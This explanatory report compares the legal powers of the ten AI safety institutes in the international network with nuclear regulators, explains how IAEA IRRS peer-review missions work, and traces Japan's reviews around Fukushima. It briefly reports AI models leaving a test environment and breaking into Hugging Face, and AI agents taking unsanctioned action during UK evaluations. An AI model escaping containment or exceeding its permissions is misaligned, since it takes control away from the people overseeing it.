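# Peer review between AI safety institutes on the model of nuclear regulators

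## What are the AI safety institutes, and what powers do they have?

Peer review between AI safety institutes is a proposal to copy a practice from nuclear safety. Countries that regulate nuclear power invite teams of foreign regulators to examine how their regulator works. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coordinates these visits through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), and each team lists in writing where the regulator falls short of the agency's safety standards. Since 2023 governments have also founded bodies that test advanced AI systems or study their risks, and ten members cooperate in an international network. A peer review would examine how one of these institutes works, not the companies that build AI. The analogy is awkward because a nuclear regulator can refuse to let a reactor run, whereas most AI institutes cannot even require a company to show them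 a model.

An institute's main product is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the American institute and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be put to good or bad use. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. The partnership gives the government a test, but a developer whose model scores badly faces no legal consequence.

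### How the institutes and the Network began

The British government acted first. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces this sequence and explains that a dedicated body made sense because the most advanced models change fast and governments had a lot of catching up to do. The governments at Bletchley declared that the capabilities behind the risks are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

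Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave. All three were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers, which were never part of the model. Araujo and colleagues also collected criticisms that were already being made in 2024. Some critics thought the institutes were too specialised, or redundant beside existing standards bodies. Others worried that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might compromise their impartiality. An outside reviewer would have good reason to examine that relationship.

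At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate, and the Network followed in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members, which are still its only members, were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Commission, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations and set four priorities: sharing research, working towards common testing practices (including joint exercises in which several institutes test the same system), interpreting test results in similar ways, and involving countries at all levels of development. Members may share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", but none of the four priorities commits them to let other members examine how they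 produced those results.

### Four changes of name

The two largest institutes, and then the Network, dropped the word "safety" from their names within a year. Britain was first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes. He said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

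The United States gave a different reason when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI's new tasks included assessing adversaries' AI systems and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Because of that second task, CAISI may not welcome a team of foreign examiners, particularly one that includes EU officials.

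By October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre.)

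In December 2025 the Network's members, meeting in San Diego, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports on a draft that used the word "re-focus".

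The three bodies gave different reasons for the changes. The British institute narrowed its subject to security, the American one criticized regulation, and the Network chose measurement, which is roughly what its members can still do together despite their political differences. None of the changes added to or reduced any institute's legal powers.

### Ten members compared

The institutes' budgets and staffing vary widely. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. That would put the British figure at around $80 million. The British AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff. The unit in Brussels that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement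 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. For several of the others, the best figures are still those that Araujo and colleagues gathered in 2024. These mix setup grants with multi-year budgets, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

Legal powers vary much less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed law and official guidance as of 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including every member of the Network except the United States. Almost every evaluation body it found had no power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The review excluded defence and national security instruments, many of which governments do not publish, so it would miss any powers in that field.

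| Member and body | Host | Legal basis | Main tasks | Staff or budget | Can it compel access, forbid a release or fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | AI Act of 2024 | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models; evaluates models | €46.5 million to set up; 36 staff in the evaluation unit | Access and fines: yes. Release: can restrict a model or take it off the market, but gives no prior approval |
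| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government decision | Tests models, often before release; safety research | Over 100 technical staff; about $80 million a year | No |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Government decision | Unclassified evaluations; voluntary standards; assessment of foreign systems | $10 million a year | No |
| Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, article 12 | Risk research; evaluation methods; standards | – | No; the science minister can order corrections and fine |
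| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Evaluation methods; guidance and standards | Unclear in 2024 | No |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Monitors and tests AI; advises regulators | A$29.9 million | No |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Funds and conducts research; testing | C$50 million | No |
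| France: INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision; no legal personality of its own | Coordinates evaluation by existing state bodies | Unclear in 2024 | No |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Research and testing methods | $37 million to set up in 2022 | No |
| Kenya | National government | No institute of its own when it joined | Takes part in the Network's work | – | No |

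Of the ten, one is a regulator, five are technical testers without legal powers, and four mainly coordinate or fund research. The last two groups overlap somewhat, since Canada's institute also does testing and Japan's writes a good deal of guidance.

### The regulator in Brussels

The EU AI Office is the only member that can compel companies to act. Its powers cover general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever products companies build on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties.

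Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave providers a year before anyone could enforce them. That year is over. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, goes through the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 by article:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access for that purpose.
- Article 93 covers corrective measures, which can go as far as taking a model off the market.
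- Article 101 covers fines.

Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, a limit also reported in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator because of these powers.

The office has started to use the mildest of these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser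 for testing.

The EU's AI Office has had little time to prove itself, and some in Brussels are impatient. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

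Even this regulator lacks a nuclear regulator's licensing power, meaning the legal authority to forbid an activity until the regulator has approved it. A developer may put a general-purpose model on the European market without asking first, and the office can intervene if it finds a breach.

### Testers without legal powers

The British institute has the strongest technical reputation of the group and depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations, and note that several other national institutes use Inspect, its open-source testing software. They also say that it has no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change this. In the autumn of 2026 it went 17 days without its usual access to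 new American models. Its tests also carry some risk. Schwab and colleagues cite the institute's July 2026 account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. An institute that runs such tests has operational practices worth inspecting, whatever its legal status.

The American centre also works through voluntary agreements. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish results.

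Since June 2026 the centre has shared this work with other agencies. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The agencies in charge must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, when they design this process, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about a particular model. Nothing in the order may be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

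How much the centre does inside this arrangement is hard to establish, because the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), did not publish it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives the centre "a role" in testing before deployment and passes on a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News found in November that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, that it had no permanent director, and that it had stopped publishing its research. That last point needs a qualification. Congress had asked about missing reports on how safely particular systems performed, but guidance on method still appears: with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the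 centre opened a draft for public comment on 24 November. ("Uplift" means the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.)

The US government has more power over models than its institute does. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for outside checks on the NSA's role, objecting that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have contracts and secure facilities, assess the evaluation standards. This domestic review would be an alternative to foreign peer review, and surely a more realistic one for classified work.

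Korea comes closest to a middle case. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and article 12 gives the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, which the British and American institutes lack. Under the Act, the institute analyses risks, develops evaluation criteria and methods, works on standards and cooperates with other countries. Enforcement falls to the Minister of Science and ICT, who can investigate suspected breaches, order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Developers of models above a set level of training compute must assess and reduce the risks of those models and report to the minister, but they do not have to give the institute access to the models.

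Japan's institute has put much of its effort into guides on evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the country's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, a year after joining the Network. The institute is meant to test systems and pass its findings to existing regulators, which keep the power to act.

### Coordinating and research bodies

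France's institute, INESIA, is organized very differently from the British original. Founded in January 2025, it brings together the state's cybersecurity agency, its computer science institute, its metrology laboratory and a digital regulation unit, each of which keeps its own staff and chain of command. A team reviewing INESIA would therefore spend most of its time at these member bodies. France also has less need for a national tester with powers, because the EU's AI Office already regulates general-purpose models sold there.

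Singapore made an existing university research centre its AI safety institute in 2024. Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether it had become similar to the British institute. Canada's institute funds much of its work through a research charity and the National Research Council. Kenya joined the Network without a dedicated institute, although Schwab and colleagues rank its draft rules for AI providers among the most demanding in their sample. If those rules pass, Kenya might have stronger law than most members but much less testing capacity.

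Each of these countries, like the UK, has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it, whereas a nuclear regulator has the reactor on its own territory. Better-drafted domestic rules would not remove this limit.

### China and India

India and China have comparable bodies outside the Network. India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a hub that assigns research to universities and other partners. In China, several research organisations presented a Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement. In February 2025 a group of leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is made up of existing bodies and has no regulatory powers of its own. Reviews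 confined to the Network would therefore leave out China, one of the two countries where companies build most of the leading models.

### A review for regulators, with few regulators to review

An IRRS team expects a regulator to authorise activities, inspect them and punish breaches, and many of its questions concern how well the regulator does these things. None of the ten institutes issues licences, so questions about licensing would not apply to any of them. In Brussels the team would find inspection and enforcement powers that are only a few months old. In London it would find a capable laboratory with no enforcement to examine. In Seoul the science minister makes the decisions, and in Washington the NSA does, so a review of either institute alone would miss the part of government that can act. The team could ask to see the minister or the NSA as well, but it would then be reviewing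 how a country controls AI, and a government that might let foreigners into its testing laboratory could easily refuse that.

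## How does an IRRS mission work?

An IRRS mission is a visit of about two weeks, but the whole process takes four to seven years, from the government's request to the follow-up mission. The host does most of the work, spending many months comparing its own system with the IAEA's safety standards before foreign reviewers check the comparison. The IAEA created the service in 2006, after years of offering separate, overlapping regulatory reviews, and counts 149 missions up to 2024.

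IRRS missions follow the procedure in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), which replaced a 2013 edition and are still current. A mission to China in summer 2025 was close to full scale. The IAEA (2025) reports that 24 people spent 12 days examining how China regulates the world's second-largest reactor fleet, with 59 units in operation and 32 more under construction.

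### The standard and the ten modules

Reviewers compare the host country with the IAEA's written safety standards, not with practice in their own countries. The standards have three levels. The Safety Fundamentals set out the basic objective and principles. The Safety Requirements state what a country has to do, using the word "shall". The Safety Guides explain how to do it, using "should", and a country may choose an equivalent measure instead.

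The backbone of an IRRS review is a volume of Safety Requirements called GSR Part 1, on the governmental, legal and regulatory framework for safety. It contains 36 numbered requirements:

- Requirements 1 to 13 concern the government, which must among other things adopt a national safety policy, set up a regulator by law and keep it independent.
- Requirements 14 and 15 concern the global safety regime, meaning international obligations and the sharing of experience between countries.
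- Requirements 16 to 36 concern the regulator itself, from its staffing to its inspections and its dealings with the public.

More than a third of the requirements apply to ministers and legislators, and a review team can criticize a law or a budget that the regulator cannot change.

For the review, the IAEA sorts the requirements into ten core modules, and the team assigns a leading expert to each.

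| Module | Subject | Requirements of GSR Part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsibilities and functions of the government | 1–7, 9–11, 13 |
| 2 | Global nuclear safety regime | 14–15 |
| 3 | Responsibilities and functions of the regulator | 16–18, 20–22, 35–36 |
| 4 | The regulator's management system | 19 |
| 5 | Authorisation (licences, permits, registrations) | 23–24 |
| 6 | Review and assessment of safety cases | 25–26 |
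| 7 | Inspection | 27–29 |
| 8 | Enforcement | 30–31 |
| 9 | Regulations and guides | 32–34 |
| 10 | Emergency preparedness and response | 8 |

The ten modules cover every requirement except Requirement 12, on making safety and security measures work together. That requirement belongs to an optional eleventh module, and the Chinese mission also covered the subject. A twelfth module is for countries new to nuclear power.

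Modules 5 to 9 cover the regulator's daily work. The team applies each module to every kind of facility and activity in the country, so it looks at how the regulator inspects hospital radiation sources as well as power stations. Other IAEA standards, such as GSR Part 3 on radiation protection, supply the detail.

The standard allows regulators either to prescribe exactly what an operator must do or to set a goal and let the operator choose the means, and an IRRS team accepts both approaches. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidelines that regulators still do not agree on how to measure regulatory effectiveness. A mission measures only how closely a country follows the IAEA's standards, and the IAEA considers close adherence a good indication that the regulator is effective.

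### The request and the scope

A mission starts when a government sends a formal request to the head of the IAEA's safety department, usually two to three years before the visit. The IAEA can suggest a review but cannot impose one. In the United States, the commissioners of the nuclear regulator decide whether to host a mission. In *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*, Gavrilas (2024) set out the staff's options for hosting one and asked the commissioners to approve the option the staff preferred.

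The IAEA then appoints one of its staff as coordinator, and the host appoints a liaison officer. Six to nine months before the visit, the coordinator and the team leader meet for about two days with the regulator's senior managers and other agencies involved. Both sides endorse written terms of reference, which set the scope, the dates and the arrangements for checking progress afterwards.

A government has limited control over the scope of its review. A full IRRS mission must cover all ten core modules and include every agency with regulatory duties, though the host may leave out minor, low-risk activities. If it wants to exclude a whole agency or a type of facility, it must formally notify the IAEA, and it gets a "limited scope" mission. This stops a government from claiming a full review when the team has seen only its best agency. China asked for the full scope, so the team met the health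 commission and the energy administration as well as the National Nuclear Safety Administration, the regulator that hosted the visit.

### The self-assessment

Before the review team visits, the host answers a long set of questions about its own system. The IAEA supplies them in a software tool called SARIS, with a question set for each module. The host reports whether each rule exists and whether officials follow it, and attaches documents as evidence. It then compares its answers with the requirements and draws up an initial action plan listing the shortcomings it found, who will fix them and by when.

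The work often takes nine months or longer, and where English is not an official language, much of the material needs translation. Regulators seem to have found this burdensome. The IAEA's *Updated Self-assessment Tool Helps Countries Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* reports that the agency revised and cut the question sets in response to users' feedback.

The host sends all its review material to the IAEA at least two months before the mission. If it is too poor to review, the coordinator can postpone the visit, though only as a last resort. The IAEA describes the mission as a peer verification of the host's own findings, so a careless self-assessment leaves the reviewers with little to verify.

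Hosts also have a reason to be candid. When the team finds a gap that the host had already identified, it says so in the final report and credits the host in the executive summary. The team still records the gap as a finding, but the government can show that it knew about the problem and had a plan.

### The team

The IAEA selects the reviewers in consultation with the host. Most are working regulators whose agencies release them for the mission, and a senior regulator leads the team. Nobody from the host country may be a member. Ideally, at least half of the reviewers have taken part in an IRRS mission before, as reviewers or hosts. A typical mission has 12 to 21 experts, and the IAEA calls finding enough of them every year a continuous challenge.

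The Chinese mission was at the upper end of the size range, with 20 regulatory experts from 17 countries, four IAEA staff members and an observer from Japan. Mark Foy, a former head of the British nuclear regulator, led the team. The experts came from countries including the United States, Russia, France, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa. Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian nuclear regulator, identified the two Russian reviewers as the head of its special security department and a specialist from a Russian technical centre for nuclear safety. They assessed how China regulates radioactive sources and fuel-cycle plants.

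American and Russian officials worked on the same review team in Beijing in 2025, when their governments agreed on very little. This was probably easier because the reviewers were assessing how a civilian regulator does its job, against a standard that the IAEA's members had already accepted.

Reviewers read the host's material before the mission. At least two weeks before it starts, each reviewer sends the team leader written first impressions of their assigned modules, and the leader sends a summary to the team and the host. The host therefore knows before the first interview roughly where to expect difficult questions.

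### Two weeks in the host country

The mission itself lasts 9 to 15 days. It opens with a meeting where the team leader explains to senior officials that the visit is neither an inspection nor an audit. The reviewers then read further documents, interview people and watch the regulator at work.

The IAEA wants the interviews to be an exchange of views rather than an interrogation. Reviewers prepare their questions in advance, start with a general one and follow it up until they have evidence for the answer. They often test the host's self-assessment. For example, if the host has written that it inspects every facility according to a plan, a reviewer asks to see the plan and talks to the inspectors who use it. Interviewees can include ministry officials, research institutes and sometimes members of parliamentary committees that draft the relevant laws.

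The team visits sites in the first four days so that it can use what it sees in its report. At a power station, for example, reviewers watch the host's inspectors carry out an inspection, then ask the operator what the regulator is like to deal with. They don't judge the power station itself. The IAEA prefers that the regulator's staff leave the room while the reviewers talk to the operator. In China the team watched regulatory work at seven sites: a hospital, a power station, a research reactor, and four others that dealt with fuel, waste, transport and radiation sources.

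Each evening the team meets for about an hour to compare observations and agree on possible findings. The host's liaison officer also attends, which makes surprises less likely and lets the host correct misunderstandings early. However, reviewers may find it harder to speak bluntly in front of the host's representative.

The mission also includes policy discussions, which begin no later than the start of the second week. Senior people from both sides discuss a difficulty that the host has chosen, preferably one that other countries share. If the subject falls under an IAEA standard, the discussion can lead to a recommendation; otherwise it is an exchange of experience. China and the IAEA team discussed the effect of rapid AI progress on regulation and the staff shortage caused by China's growing number of reactors, which rose from 32 in operation in 2016 to 59 by the 2025 mission.

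### How a finding gets its name

The team sorts its findings into recommendations, suggestions and good practices, largely according to the wording of the standard. If the host's arrangements for meeting a Safety Requirement are missing, incomplete or poorly carried out, the team must make a recommendation. It makes a suggestion when the host meets the requirement but could do better, often by following a Safety Guide more closely.

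Requirements in the standard use "shall", but the report uses the weaker "should" for recommendations and "should consider" for suggestions. Each finding appears in a box that gives the observed facts, the passage of the standard it is based on and the proposed action. Recommendations and suggestions also name the body responsible.

The first full-scope mission to the United Kingdom used the stronger wording, for example, when it found that the government should publish a single, formal statement of its national policy and strategy for safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK*. The first requirement of GSR Part 1 covers this policy and strategy, and the finding makes the government, not the regulator, responsible for acting. If the team had judged that existing British documents already met the requirement, but that a single statement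 would be easier to use, it would have written that the government "should consider" publishing one.

In Lithuania's case in May 2026, the mission report contained 5 recommendations and 8 suggestions, according to *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026) by VATESI, the Lithuanian nuclear regulator. VATESI added that the experts had found no significant non-conformities. Since every recommendation marks some shortfall against a requirement, that shortfall can evidently be quite small.

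A good practice is an arrangement that is clearly better than what reviewers generally see elsewhere and that other regulators might copy. In China the team identified the regulator's use of AI tools in decision-making, oversight and knowledge management, and its regular high-level meetings with the leaders of the nuclear industry. Reviewers can still mention something commendable that doesn't meet this standard in the text as a "good performance".

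The team also asked China to clarify its strategies for protecting people in a nuclear emergency, document how it develops inspection plans, set up a programme to oversee safety culture, and keep its rules in line with the latest IAEA standards. The IAEA's announcement listed these as "recommendations and suggestions" without separating the two, so readers cannot tell from it alone which mark a failure to meet a requirement and which are optional improvements.

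The IAEA rightly warns in its guidelines against ranking countries by their totals. A country with power reactors, fuel plants and several regulatory agencies gives a team far more to comment on than one with a few hospital machines.

### The report and its publication

Reviewers start drafting the report in the first days of the mission and add to it daily. Team members who took no part in the interviews for a chapter check it for errors and contradictions. The host then comments on the draft before the closing meeting, and the team hands over a preliminary report when it leaves.

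After the visit, the host gets a further period for comments, but it may correct only facts. The recommendations and suggestions are settled by then, and the team has the final decision on them. The guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point, because they also have the team leader tell the host that the final report needs the host's approval. A determined government might try to use that approval as leverage, although the guidelines explicitly limit its comments.

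The IAEA aims to issue the final report within two months of receiving the host's comments. For the first 90 days, the host decides whether anyone outside the team and the IAEA may see it. After that, the IAEA publishes the report unless the host specifically asks to keep it restricted.

The IAEA normally issues a press release as soon as the mission ends, so the main conclusions are public months before the full report. Japan's most recent mission ended on 6 February 2026. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) records that the final report arrived on 6 May, and the authority had put it online by 13 May. China's government announced at the end of its mission that it planned to publish the report. The British government required ministers to agree before its first full report could be published.

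### The follow-up mission

The host then updates its action plan to address the findings. Lithuania's two regulators, for example, were to draft a plan together and submit it to the government. Nobody can compel a country to carry out its plan, because the IAEA leaves that decision to the national authorities.

Two to four years after the first visit, a smaller team should return to see what the country has done. The IAEA prefers to include some members of the original team. The team judges progress against the standards that applied at the time of the first mission, even if the IAEA has since revised them. It then marks each recommendation or suggestion as open, closed, or closed "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion". The third option means that a finding can be closed before the host has finished the work.

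Belgium kept to the schedule, with a mission in 2023 and a follow-up in March 2026 (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Praises Belgium’s Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*). Follow-up visits are shorter than first missions. The one described in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) lasted seven days.

Ideally, a new full mission takes place after ten years and begins with the issues the last one left open. Outside the EU this timetable isn't binding, because both the mission and the follow-up take place only if the government requests them. China, for example, hosted its first IRRS mission in 2010, the follow-up six years later, and the next full review nine years after that.

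### The duty to invite a review in the EU

EU countries have less choice, because the Nuclear Safety Directive of 2009 requires each member state, at least every ten years, to assess its regulatory framework and invite an international peer review of the relevant parts. The EU moved this duty from article 9(3) to article 8e when it amended the directive in 2014. Member states must also report the outcome to the European Commission and to one another, which limits a government's ability to keep an embarrassing review private.

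The directive does not name the IRRS, but the IAEA's service is the usual way to fulfil the duty, and the EU has helped pay for it. The IAEA describes a series of funding agreements with the Commission, starting in 2011. The money supported missions, training for reviewers and better self-assessment tools. EU funds also helped pay for the 2018 revision of the guidelines, which countries outside the EU use too.

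The law made the invitation compulsory but left the rest of the procedure much as it was. The reviewers are still colleagues from other regulators, and their findings are still advice. Under the directive, a member state must invite a review at least every ten years, but it would meet this particular obligation even if it rejected all of the team's recommendations.

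## Have IRRS reviews changed the regulators they examined?

Japan changed its law and retrained its nuclear inspectors after an IRRS mission in 2016. A mission in 2007 had criticised the same inspection rules, but Japan did not change them then, and the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. The effect of a review therefore depends heavily on the government that receives it. Japan has hosted four missions, in 2007, 2016, 2020 and 2026, so some findings can be tracked for almost twenty years. But this is only one country, and most of the evidence comes from the IAEA and the Japanese regulator, which both have an interest in showing that the reviews were worthwhile.

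### What the 2007 team found

In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries spent six days examining the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then Japan's regulator. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. At Japan's request, the team looked only at nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) contains 10 recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices.

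NISA was part of the energy agency within the economy ministry, both of which promoted nuclear power. The IAEA standard then in force required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of anyone who promotes nuclear technology, and the review team concluded that NISA was. The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. It suggested only that the law could express NISA's independence more clearly in future.

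In hindsight, the verdict on NISA's independence was the team's worst misjudgement, and the same report contains evidence against it. The economy minister signed the reactor licences. Many NISA officials had joined the ministry straight from university and moved between its departments every few years, so an official could regulate nuclear power in one job and promote it in the next.

The team was more critical of how Japan divided the work. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission supervised NISA, double-checked its licensing reviews and wrote many of the guides NISA applied. A third body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, carried out some of the inspections. The team found that the responsibilities of these bodies "seem intertwined", even though the law defined them. It recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the commission, and that NISA take main responsibility for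 regulations and guides.

The team found that Japanese law fixed the type and frequency of inspections, and that NISA could not easily change either. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but they could inspect, interview staff and demand certain information only during set periods. Outside those periods, some of their access depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect at any time. It also wanted a clearer legal basis for shutting down a badly run plant, because the existing one was clear only for faulty equipment.

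The finding most relevant to the 2011 Fukushima accident was much weaker. The team recorded that Japan had no legal rules on accidents more severe than a plant's designers had planned for, because the authorities considered the plants safe enough through prevention. NISA had strongly urged operators to prepare for such accidents, but any measures they took were voluntary. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to the subject, but didn't recommend binding rules.

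The team's summary listed five priorities: the roles of NISA and the commission, human and organisational factors, staff planning, relations with industry, and NISA's management system (its written procedures for running its own work). The list did not include inspectors' access or severe accidents, so a minister who read only the summary would have missed both.

The team commended Japan for updating its laws after incidents and for investigating major events thoroughly, and it thought NISA's programme for managing relations with operators and the public reflected best practice. If anything, the team worried that NISA was too hard on the industry. It had the impression that NISA directed and overruled operators instead of listening to them, and it suggested building more trust.

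The review team wrote this even though it knew that operators had falsified data and covered up events. It named the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, as one of those that had falsified data. It treated the government's investigation of the cover-ups as a success and accepted NISA's statement that the agency had seen no sign of new ones since improving its inspections.

### What happened before and after Fukushima

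Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the next review team, said in January 2016 that Japan had never acted on the 2007 mission's inspection finding, according to Claims Journal. He was talking only about inspections, so Japan may have acted on some of the other findings. A follow-up team would usually have come between 2009 and 2011 to check, but none did, and the next IRRS team arrived in 2016.

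In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Government, parliamentary and private investigations later blamed complacency, poor crisis management, a failure to keep up with international standards, and collusion between regulators and industry. The 2007 team had touched on several of these subjects but misjudged NISA's relationship with industry. Both descriptions of NISA may have been partly true, since a regulator can be overbearing about details and still give way on expensive safety measures.

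The accident would probably have happened even if Japan had acted on every finding, although it might have been less severe. None of the 28 recommendations and suggestions concerned tsunamis, and an inspector with unlimited access to a plant would still have been checking it against inadequate rules. Binding rules on severe accidents might have helped more, but the review team had not asked for them. Fukushima is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems for the claim that Japan ignored a warning, because the warning it ignored was about inspections and the team had made only a mild suggestion about severe accidents.

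In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent body with greater powers. Nineteen experts from 17 countries reviewed the NRA in January 2016. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) recognised two good practices. Japan had created an independent and transparent regulator, and the NRA had quickly written the lessons of the Fukushima accident into its rules, including those on natural hazards and severe accidents. Japan's largest reforms were therefore on the two matters where the 2007 team had been mildest, and they resulted from the accident rather than from the IRRS.

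The law on inspecting plants, however, remained mostly unchanged almost five years after the accident. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the 2016 team, told reporters that the system was "very complex and very rigid" and that inspectors should be free to go where they wanted in any plant at any time. He was repeating the 2007 recommendation in plainer words. Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's chairman, accepted the criticism.

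Altogether the team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. Besides its advice on inspections, it asked Japan to attract and train competent staff, coordinate better between the agencies that regulate radiation, finish the NRA's management system, pay more attention to radiation protection, prepare for emergencies involving radiation sources, and plan for decommissioning throughout the life of a facility.

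Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* reported that the NRA announced plans for training and new legislation a week after the government received the final report. Japan's 150 inspection staff took a two-week course, whereas the 1,000 inspectors in the United States trained for two years.

### Which findings Japan closed

Japan's government requested a follow-up mission in August 2017, and the team came in January 2020. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to Japan* (2020), the team closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions, or 85% of all findings.

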